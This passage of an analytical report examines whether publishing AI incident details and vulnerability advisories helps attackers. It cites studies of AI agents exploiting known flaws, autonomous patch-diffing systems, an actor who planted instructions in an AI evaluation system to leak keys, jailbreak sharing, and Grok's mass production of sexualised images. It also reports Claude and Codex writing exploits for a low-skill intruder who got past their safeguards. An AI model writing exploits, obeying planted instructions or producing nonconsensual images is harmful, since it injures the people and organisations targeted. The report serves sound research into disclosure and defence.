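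The counts also measure attempts, many of which must have reached servers that were already patched or did not run Artifactory at all. But TecnoAndroid's *JFrog Artifactory sotto attacco*, citing Wiz, reports that between 49% and 62% of reachable Artifactory servers were vulnerable to at least one of the three exploited flaws.

### Did the incident draw attackers to Artifactory?

Artifactory had been in the news for a month when JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-82329. From the coverage in July, a criminal who had never heard of the product could have learnt that it was valuable, that it had serious flaws and that organisations had to patch it themselves.

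The August attacks resemble what OpenAI described. According to SC Media, OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the agents' first Artifactory zero-day had involved forging tokens, and that the agents had then controlled the server through a Groovy plugin. Groovy is a programming language administrators can use to extend Artifactory. The attackers Wiz saw from 15 August also obtained tokens they should not have had and installed Groovy plugins.

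But any intruder with administrator rights might have chosen these plugins, because they are Artifactory's own way of running extra code. The means of entry were also available elsewhere, since by 12 August both of the flaws that the attackers combined had public entries describing what each did. No download record, copied code or confession connects the attackers with OpenAI's talk.

The advisory, the patch and the public code are enough to explain the attacks on CVE-2026-82329. Attackers targeted React2Shell within hours of disclosure, even though no AI incident had drawn attention to the product. The scanning for CVE-2026-82329 also suggests no particular interest in Artifactory. According to Fastly, attackers in one surge on 2 September sent requests to thousands of targets without checking whether they ran the product. These attackers were probably trying the newest exploit on any target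 they could reach.

The incident may still have contributed by encouraging someone to examine Artifactory more closely and find the new flaw. The Stack notes that JFrog credited nobody with the discovery and that OpenAI did not mention the flaw in its technical account, so it is unclear how it was found. If publicity did lead to the discovery, it led to the patch as well as the attacks.

Counts of internet scans for Artifactory servers in July and August would help show whether the publicity drew attackers. A rise after 27 July but before the advisories of 12 August would be fairly good evidence that it did. Fastly's figures cannot show this because they start on 28 August and cover only one flaw. On present evidence, the incident is not needed to explain the attacks, although it may have played some role.

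### Attacks before and after disclosure

One product in one summer can't show what disclosure usually does. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied many flaws, using records of which files had appeared on 11 million computers and when. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times.

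This is what one would expect if a few attackers discover flaws and many others wait to hear about them. However, it does not measure uplift, because somebody had already thought all 18 flaws worth attacking, and some of the growth may have come from the original attackers hurrying before customers patched.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, come closer to a comparison. They used security alerts to compare attacks on two groups of flaws. In the "full disclosure" group, the finder had published the details immediately. In the "limited disclosure" group, the details had first gone privately to people who could prepare a defence. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, spread attacks faster and exposed more of the potential targets to attack. It did not change the total number of attacks.

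Full disclosure could still be harmful despite that last result, because earlier attacks hit more organisations that have not yet patched, so the same number of attempts can do more damage. The result does fit the idea that criminals mostly switch between opportunities. Full disclosure might help them a good deal over the first week but very little over a year. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that nobody assigned flaws to the two groups at random, which statistics can only partly correct. A researcher may be more likely to publish everything at once when a flaw is easy to exploit or the vendor ignores warnings, and either could bring earlier attacks whatever the researcher did.

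Both studies are old, and attackers have since become quicker. *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) identified 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE entry became public. Those first attackers cannot have learnt from the entry, though later ones may have. For the other 71%, publication came first, so attackers may have learnt from the entry, but the timing does not prove that they did.

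A figure like this describes only flaws that somebody exploited. Vendors and researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year, and criminals ignore most of them. CVE-2026-82329 was also atypical because it affected default settings in a widely used product and could be exploited without a password. The first heavy traffic came about 72 hours after its disclosure. Criminals may exploit similar flaws as quickly, but they won't necessarily act that fast on every technical detail a company might publish.

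### How an AI incident report differs from an advisory

When a vendor fixes a software flaw, the patch often reveals the flaw. JFrog described CVE-2026-82329 in one sentence, but it had to send the patch to every customer who ran their own server, and criminals could study that patch. A longer description would have saved them some time. When an AI company repairs its own servers, outsiders receive no patch to study. Its incident report may be the only place where attackers could learn the method, so each detail in it could matter more than the same detail in a software advisory.

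However, once the company has fixed the weakness, a criminal has to adapt the method to a similar one elsewhere. This takes more work than running a published exploit against thousands of addresses, which is all that many attackers can do.

Some criminals can adapt a method quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor, GTG-50020, who planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system. The system then disclosed the credentials it held, including keys for several companies' AI models. The actor went on to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days with similar techniques, making small changes for each target.

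GTG-50020 developed its own method, so the case is not an example of uplift from publication. But it shows what a criminal of this class could do with a method published by someone else. The attacks required only that the thirty companies had built systems in which an AI model read text from strangers and had access to valuable keys, not that they ran the same product. Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty attacks succeeded, and the actor failed in its main aim of reaching an unreleased Claude model.

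Each of the thirty companies would have had to change how its own system treated untrusted text, or move the keys out of reach, because no single patch could have protected them all. A method like this could therefore stay useful for much longer than CVE-2026-82329, which a customer could fix with one update.

It would also be much harder to study. Fastly could count attacks on the Artifactory flaw because every attempt contained the same recognisable element. Malicious instructions in ordinary language can be worded in many ways, so a criminal who borrowed the idea from a report would not need to copy its wording. Researchers who tried to repeat Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison for AI incidents would have trouble even counting the attacks.

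## Can AI turn a description into a working attack for someone with little skill?

Security researchers and vendors often describe a flaw publicly but withhold the code that exploits it. They reason that the description is enough for defenders but not for most attackers, because only experts can build an exploit from it. By that reasoning, a novice could do nothing with OpenAI's report on the July breach, because it contains no code.

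Building an exploit is slow even for experts, and most beginners would presumably give up. The *CyberGym* paper (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents' hacking skills, cites an earlier study in which experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports, and much longer when nobody had published a usable proof of concept.

An AI agent can now do much of this work. It reads the description, searches the program's code for the relevant part, writes an input meant to trigger the flaw, runs it, and revises it if it fails. The attacker doesn't need to understand any of these steps. The protection that still comes from leaving out the attack code therefore depends on how good the agents are. Researchers can measure this by giving the same agent different amounts of information about the same flaws.

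### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, 14 of them from the CVE catalogue. These included flaws in website plugins, Python packages and a program that isolates pieces of software from one another. The researchers set up vulnerable copies of the software and let an agent attack them. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-4, connected by a 91-line program to a web browser, web search, a command line and tools for writing and running code.

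The GPT-4 agent had five tries at each flaw. With the catalogue's description, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once, and a single try succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none. When the researchers withheld the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 (7%).

The description helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them. Without it, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. It stopped after an average of 21 steps, about as many as the 24 it took with the description. Fang and colleagues suspect this was partly because the model could handle only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that could keep going longer might have done better without the description.

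GPT-4 probably had not memorised the answers, because eleven of the flaws became public after its training data ended, and it exploited nine of those when given the description. A more serious problem is that the agent could search the web, so it might have used the description to find longer accounts of the flaw or even somebody else's exploit. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much all the public information about a flaw helps than of how much a description alone does. The sample was also small, at fifteen flaws, and included only those the researchers could reproduce.

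The attacks were cheap, at an average of $3.52 per try, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues estimated that an expert would cost $25 per flaw, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour. If each flaw took five hours, as in the study that Wang and colleagues cite, the expert would cost $250, although the flaws in that study may have been harder.

### CyberGym's four levels of detail

GPT-4 is long out of date. CyberGym tested newer models on a much larger sample of 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. All are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. The agent always receives the vulnerable source code and has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the corrected one. The levels differ in what else the agent receives.

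| Level | What the agent receives besides the vulnerable code | Situation it imitates | Success rate of GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Searching for an unknown flaw | 3.5% |
| 1 | A short description | Reading an advisory without code | 9.4% |
| 2 | The description and a record of where the program crashed | Reading a detailed technical report | Well above level 1 |
| 3 | All of that, plus the patch and the corrected code | Attacking people who have not installed a public fix | Well above level 1 |

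The median description was only 24 words, but descriptions raised the number of flaws that GPT-4.1 could reproduce from about 53 to 141. The rise at the next two levels suggests that an exact location or a patch helps agents, as it does people, much more than a general account.

However, the test probably overstates how much an ordinary advisory helps. Wang and colleagues excluded flaws whose descriptions lacked details such as the approximate location and cause. JFrog's single sentence about CVE-2026-82329 gave no method, so it might have helped an agent less. The results are also weaker for recent flaws. Of the 142 made public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced five without a description and eight with one. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the older and newer flaws.

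Level 0 also understates what an agent can do unaided, because it counts only the flaw the researchers had in mind, while an intruder would usually accept any flaw that worked. While trying to reproduce particular flaws, the agents found nine others that nobody had reported, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

Even with a description, the best models of 2025 usually failed to reproduce the flaws. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of them, and GPT-5 reproduced 22% of a sample of 300 when allowed to reason at length. These scores are far below GPT-4's 87% in the earlier experiment, probably because the tasks were harder. The median project had about 387,000 lines of code, and many of the flaws required long, precisely constructed inputs.

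A crash shows that the flaw exists, but an intruder who wants to read files or control the machine usually has more work to do. CyberGym does not measure whether an agent could do that work for a beginner.

### How the value of a description changes as models improve

These experiments supply both terms of the subtraction that defines uplift. For the GPT-4 agent, with five tries at each flaw, the result is:

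uplift = 13/15 (with the description) − 1/15 (without it) = 12/15, or 80 percentage points

The same subtraction gives 5.9 points for GPT-4.1 in CyberGym. The two results are not comparable because the flaws, the number of tries and the definition of success all differed.

In the same experiment, GPT-3.5 exploited nothing even with the descriptions, so publishing them gave its users no uplift. For GPT-4 the uplift was 80 points. In this case, the better model made publication more dangerous because the weaker one could not use what it read. Models, like people, seem to gain most from published details when they are skilled enough to use them but not so skilled that they don't need them.

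A description can also add little because the model rarely needs it. A model that exploits 95% of flaws unaided can gain at most five percentage points from descriptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later model succeeds 90% of the time without a description and 98% with one. That model would be far more dangerous than the GPT-4 agent, but publication would add only eight points to its success rate, a tenth of what it added for the GPT-4 agent.

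There are signs that models are becoming less dependent on published descriptions. Wang and colleagues gave agents the current code of 431 projects without describing any flaws. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a follow-up to the GPT-4 experiment showed that teams of agents that passed messages to one another could exploit flaws with no published description.

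In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems, as BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* recounts. A month later Google reported the first attacker it had identified who apparently used AI to find a zero-day and build an exploit for it. Google says it stopped the mass attack this attacker was planning, according to The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack*.

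It is still unclear whether the uplift has fallen, or by how much. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to CyberGym, tests agents on the whole process from discovering a flaw to patching it. But there seems to be no published comparison of how the leading models of 2026 perform with and without a description.

The best evidence so far comes from what attackers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 already public flaws a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so these flaws account for most of the growth.

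Google suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patches, announcements and published code than to look for new flaws. This is plausible even for attackers whose models could find new flaws. If it costs $1,000 for a model to find a flaw by itself and $10 to exploit one from a description (invented numbers again), the description is still valuable to anyone who lacks $1,000 or is in a hurry. OpenAI reported that its own agents used a published exploit during the July breach, although they had also found zero-days.

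The figures have other explanations too. Attackers had more public flaws to choose from, since monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Google's averages also don't show the jump to 22 zero-days in August, which may be an outlier or the start of a change.

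AI is probably responsible for some of the extra disclosures. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. Stronger models might therefore make each description less valuable to attackers but also give them many more to use.

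### An amateur with Claude Code and Codex

Skilled researchers set up the agents in these experiments. In 2024 a novice would have had to build one, but by 2026 ready-made coding agents were on sale, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

In June 2026 the security researchers OALABS published an account of a man who had used Claude and Codex to break into companies. He had installed them on a server he had hacked, and the researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions from it. The logs contained his prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and their objections to some requests, according to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The logs documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

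The attacker's prompts were often vague, but Claude supplied the missing details, according to researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude examined companies' internet-facing services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code and checked whether it had gained access. OALABS also discusses exploits the agents produced for publicly known flaws. The attacker bypassed most of the agents' safeguards with little difficulty.

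This is strong evidence that AI can replace much of the skill an intruder used to need. If this man was as inexperienced as his prompts suggest, he would have had little chance of breaching even one of the companies without AI. But nobody has compared how the same man with the same agents would do when the flaws are public and when they are not, which is the comparison needed to judge the effect of publication.

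The logs could help, because they record what the agents did before each break-in. If an agent opened an advisory and then attacked the flaw it described, an investigator could use that record, rather than timing or resemblance, to show that the advisory played a part. As with GTG-10007, the investigator still would not know whether the agent would have found the flaw without the advisory.

The man may have gained nothing from the 14 breaches, though his victims still had to deal with them. For each company, Claude drafted a report estimating what the stolen data was worth. Most of the models' refusals came when he asked how to turn the data into money, but he eventually obtained a list of suggestions that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. The logs contain no confirmation that he made any money. He could have sold something without telling the agents, but the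 lack of confirmation is consistent with the idea that breaking into a network and profiting from it take different skills.

Cisco's security group, Talos, found similar cases in AI chat logs that other hackers had accidentally left exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that people of all skill levels were using AI to develop attacks and find exploitable flaws. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes some of the code as "very sophisticated".

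Both collections come from people careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could find them. They can help show what a beginner can do with an agent, but they can't be used to estimate how many beginners try and fail. Skilled criminals who delete their logs would not appear in them.

In another case, AI seems to have failed at this. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released patches for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed proofs of concept then appeared online, but none of them worked. AI had probably written them, according to Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026). Their publishers had the patch and a model that would write code, but apparently couldn't tell that the code didn't work. Someone may still have produced a working exploit and kept quiet about it.

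An agent that tests its own exploits removes part of this difficulty, and attackers no longer have to build one. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that attackers had been using since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals and others. Google saw attackers using several similar kits, which could find and exploit simple flaws and try another approach when an attempt failed. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the kits were fairly easy to detect because they operated quickly rather than stealthily.

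The cost of access to strong models might keep some beginners out. In September Google still described it as one of the main barriers. But criminals also sell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure use. One of the GPT-4 agent's attempts in 2024 used about 350,000 tokens, which would cost about 3 cents to $9 at those prices. Recent agents may use far more because they work for longer.

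### Patches that reveal the flaw

Besides a description, an agent can work from a patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program, which used to take a skilled person a lot of time.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers who have automated this process. Google found exploit_agent, a system that used several AI models, on a server left open to the internet. The system continuously compared popular web applications before and after their makers announced patches, looked for the flaw each patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and, without needing human approval, launched it at sites that had not updated.

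This change was recent. In early September, Google had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Kelli Vanderlee, a senior Google analyst, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that exploit_agent was the first case her team had identified in which AI did everything from discovering the flaw to breaking in.

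The server also held data stolen from victims. Some of it may have come from exploit_agent's attacks, but the server also had password-guessing scripts, so the data alone doesn't show how well the exploits worked. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one called the system a "pilot". Google did not name a group.

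Whoever assembled exploit_agent was probably not a beginner. But once somebody had built such a system, a low-skill misuser could run it, just as beginners already run other people's exploits. An ordinary exploit works against one flaw and becomes less useful as people install the patch, but a system that reads each new patch would keep supplying its user with new exploits.

This changes what a vendor can achieve by withholding details. Suppose a vendor releases a patch and describes the flaw in one vague sentence to give customers time to install it. The vague description used to protect customers from anyone who couldn't analyse the patch. If an agent can analyse it in an afternoon, the description delays anyone with such an agent by only an afternoon. It may still hold back people with weaker agents, but it also leaves defenders without details they could use to detect an attack, unless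 they analyse the patch the same way.

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains why this task suits AI better than searching for zero-days. A model looking for an unknown flaw has to search an entire program, but a model with a patch only has to read the two versions of the code and the vendor's notes. CyberGym's level 3 roughly imitates this situation, and GPT-4.1 did much better at that level than with a description alone.

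In late August 2026, two flaws became public in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. Infobae reported that the security company Huntress and other researchers used AI to generate working exploits in less than a day. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise reported that an attacker had hit hundreds of organisations, probably using AI models to build and test the exploits and draw up a list of targets.

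The researchers were professionals, so a beginner could expect to be no faster. The attack came after publication, but that doesn't show what the attacker had read. Some attackers had exploited both flaws as zero-days before the disclosure, so they needed no advisory or patch. GreyNoise's attacker may have been one of them, but the campaign began only after the details were public, so it looks more like the work of someone who had just learned of the flaws.

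Secrecy can help more before a fix is released, because attackers have no patch to compare with the vulnerable code. But a project that develops its software in public can still reveal a flaw by accident. Someone published a demonstration video and corrected code before PHP released its official patches on 21 October, so a vague advisory would not have stopped anyone from comparing the versions early.

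An AI company that repairs its own servers releases no patch, and outsiders usually have no copy of its software. An agent working from the incident report would have no code to search or practise on, so it would have to test its guesses against live systems, where each failed attempt might raise an alarm. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this, since their agents always had a vulnerable copy to attack. Details that such a company omits from its report are therefore much harder to recover than details that JFrog omits from an Artifactory advisory.

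## When do published details of misuse work as a recipe?

Some people misuse AI without breaking into anything, by asking a model for something harmful, such as a sexual picture of a classmate or instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and many add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Getting past these safeguards is called jailbreaking. The amateur who used Claude and Codex to enter companies' networks had to find companies with weak servers, but a person jailbreaking a model needs only an account and a prompt. A published prompt could therefore be useful as soon as it appears.

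How useful published details of misuse are to an attacker depends on how much the attacker must still do with the AI's output to cause harm. A fake sexual picture can harm the person in it as soon as somebody posts it, but laboratory instructions harm nobody until someone carries them out, and the person who obtained them may lack the skill.

### Exact wording and kinds of request

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) divide a jailbreak into an exploit, the text that gets around the safeguards, and a payload, the harmful question. In the general-purpose jailbreaks they study, the exploit contains a blank, and the user only has to fill in a question. This is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's "script kiddie" case, since the user doesn't have to know why the text works.

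A report might instead reveal only that the user presented the request as fiction. A reader who wants to repeat this has to write a prompt, see whether the model refuses, and try again if it does. That takes more effort than pasting a published prompt, but much less than building an exploit from a software advisory, because anybody can write a few sentences.

Ordinary users also seem to jailbreak chatbots without elaborate wording. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analyzed 2.2 million chatbot conversations. In about 110,000 of them the user's messages were toxic, and in a third of those the model's replies were toxic too. The users' messages in these conversations were hardly more complex than ordinary chat on measures such as vocabulary and predictability. However, the paper's definition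 of a successful jailbreak is loose, and would include trading insults with a chatbot that had never refused anything.

Creo and colleagues worry that researchers could publish more sophisticated prompts than the public would write, and that laypeople would then copy them. They did not measure whether this happens, but many people could try. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had first refused, often out of curiosity or for fun. Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether these users wrote the wording themselves.

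Exact wording is also the easiest detail for a developer to act on, since a filter can block a known text as soon as somebody reports it. A description of the kind of request is harder for an attacker to use but stays useful for longer. Security testers disagree about how much harm publishing exact prompts does. In *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem* (2025), Disesdi Susanna Cox argued that published attack prompts endanger the testers' own clients, because an attacker can turn one prompt into endless variations and no patch stops them all. In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (2025), Miessler replied that capable attackers already know how to generate such variations automatically. He added that careful testers may share a technique or a category of attack, but they hold back the exact text that worked on a client.

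Cox and Miessler were arguing about prompt injection, which means planting instructions for somebody else's AI system, as GTG-50020 did. The trade-off is much the same for jailbreaks. Miessler's reply is a version of Hobbs's claim about rogues and has the same weakness, because withholding the text denies low-skill misusers the one part they could have used immediately.

Anthropic withheld the prompts from its account of GTG-20006, a suspected Russian espionage group. It described the tasks that the group gave Claude, such as rebuilding malware, so other AI companies can still learn what behaviour to look for.

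### The images made with Grok

Withholding a prompt's wording achieves nothing when an ordinary request works. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Grok often did so, in many cases without a jailbreak, and posted the results publicly.

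The best counts come from Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that studies online abuse. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the details of CCDH's sample. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* also includes an early estimate by the AI detection company Copyleaks.

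| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 22 to 30 December | All images Grok posted on X | 311,762 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | All images Grok posted on X | More than 4.4 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3.0 million (65%) |
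| Copyleaks | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | About one a minute |

CCDH's figure is higher partly because its definition covered men and children, and anyone in revealing clothing, including swimwear. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is rougher than the total because it is extrapolated from 101 images in a sample of 20,000. Neither count shows how many of the people pictured had agreed. Copyleaks' figure is about 1,440 images a day, against roughly 200,000 for the others, but it covers only the images that Copyleaks observed, and the company called it conservative.

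The total number of images rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. Nobody seems to have published a count of sexualised images for the earlier period, so those could have risen by a larger or smaller factor.

On 31 December Musk posted a picture, made with Grok, of himself in a bikini, and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. According to Conger and colleagues, interest in Grok's image editing surged that day. The posts drew a huge audience to the tool and also showed that audience what it would produce, so publicity alone may not explain the rise. After that, each public request gave everyone who saw it the wording, proof that it worked and a target who might be somebody they knew.

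Press coverage alone had no recorded effect on this scale. In May 2025, the technology publication 404 Media published Emanuel Maiberg's article *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). Seven months later, Grok was posting only about 35,000 images of all kinds a day, compared with about 490,000 a day after Musk's posts. There could have been a smaller surge in May that died down by December. No counts for the months in between seem to be public.

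Visibility therefore looks more important than news coverage, though the two are hard to separate once a surge has begun. Outraged posts and articles about the images also helped more people find out where to get them. If X made the editing tool easier to find or use in the same week, that would have raised the numbers too.

Usage figures for Grok's separate app and website could help to show whether the rise on X came from news coverage or from users seeing one another's requests. The app and website continued to generate sexual images after X restricted the public account, but they did so in private, so their users could read the news without seeing other people's requests. If this use had risen as steeply as it did on X, that would suggest news coverage was the cause, while little change would suggest it was the visible requests. xAI presumably has these figures, but Conger and colleagues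 do not report them.

Other evidence that publicity increases demand is thin. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where most posts asked for fake sexual images of real people. After the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing such images, posts there rose relative to a statistical estimate of what would have happened without it. News about the law might have given people the idea. But the p-value was 0.10, so chance can't be ruled out with much confidence, and 4chan had been offline for eleven days that April, which makes the comparison less reliable.

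X's response shows how hard it is to block a kind of request. On 8 January it limited image creation through the public account to paying users, which reduced the number of images considerably. The following week it announced that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A user who knew only that Grok would alter clothing could find this out in a few minutes.

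### Who copies and who invents

When a model does refuse, someone has to find a way around the refusal. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* reports that Maiberg spent a couple of years following a Telegram group whose members shared workarounds for various image generators. Only a few members of a group like this need to devise workarounds, because the rest can copy and paste them.

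*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent study of how such knowledge spreads. The researchers collected 282,154 comments from 4chan threads devoted to fake sexual images of real people, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all written between June and November 2025. They labelled a sample by hand according to what each writer was doing, then trained a program to label the rest of the 4chan comments. Some writers shared images they had made, and some asked for images or tools. Others, whom the researchers call educators, shared tools and guides and helped people who got stuck.

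Educators were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a user began making images. This is an association, and someone who has already decided to start will naturally look for a teacher. The figure also relies on the 391 users who posted under a name, who wrote only about 4% of the 4chan comments. The other users were anonymous, so nobody could follow them across posts.

Besides prompts, users exchanged whole image models and LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a model to a particular subject. Medeiros and colleagues found 156 of these on 4chan, made to imitate 141 female celebrities. A LoRA can work with as few as 20 pictures of the target. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer doesn't have to get past a company's filter, but they have to install and configure the software, and a beginner needs help with that. Reddit users more often promoted paid services that do everything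 for the customer. The researchers found links to 54 of these services.

Many people ask others for the images instead of learning to make them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identified 16,876 such requests on 4chan, about a fifth of all posts in its data. Three-quarters of the requests concerned people who were not celebrities. The researchers could match only 22.6% of the requests to a response. Perhaps asking was easier than following a guide. Either way, these people wanted a finished picture, and a published recipe would have been of little use to them unless following it was as easy as asking Grok.

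The available figures on how long jailbreak prompts circulate come from an older paper, *Do Anything Now* (2023), which sorted prompts shared online into 131 clusters of similar texts. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts each. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these clusters over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for the larger clusters. The prompts may have stopped working before people stopped sharing them.

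Indirect evidence from Piet and colleagues suggests that people copied jailbreaks more than they invented new ones. The researchers trained a filter on the first month of a set of jailbreak prompts from 2023 and tested it on the following months. It missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% after nine months, so even at the end about 94% resembled the early ones closely enough for the filter to recognise. However, some of the repetition comes from the way the researchers built the dataset. One of their sources was a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and they sampled its prompts for each day in proportion to the votes, so popular prompts appeared repeatedly.

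No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested, week by week, how long each copied prompt keeps defeating a company's safeguards. A developer could do this with its own records, which would show when a text first appeared, how many accounts then pasted it and when it stopped working. Matching text would also be good evidence of copying, at least for long prompts, since two people could easily think of the same five-word request.

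### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, someone who gets an answer from a model still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

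The main test was a sequence of three tasks that model the production of a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The same subtraction as before gives:

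uplift from AI = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

The difference between the groups was nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.759), and one more success in the AI group would have all but erased it, so it doesn't show that AI got in the way. With so few successes, the trial could also have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, and calculated afterwards that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with the AI group doing anywhere from a quarter as well as the internet group to more than two and a half times as well.

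There were signs that AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group generally got further through the procedures. But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and chemicals to use, and beginners would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like, which is difficult to learn from text.

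The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, so the AI group was roughly like novices with a copied jailbreak that always works. If that comparison holds, the trial suggests that even a perfect jailbreak of a mid-2025 model would have helped beginners too little for a trial of this size to detect. It is weaker evidence about newer models, people with some training, or teams. Participants also didn't have to obtain equipment and materials themselves, a step that would presumably have stopped some of them from starting.

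The trial did not test what a published incident report adds. Both groups could search the internet, so both could have read any public account, and nobody gave either group a report. A test of publication would give everyone the same models and internet access but give only one group the report, much as Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without descriptions of the flaws. Researchers could do this safely with a harmless procedure and an account of how an earlier beginner got through it. I expect such an account would help most if it covered the mistakes, because a person who has never grown cells may not know that theirs are dying.

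### Al-Zawahiri's memo

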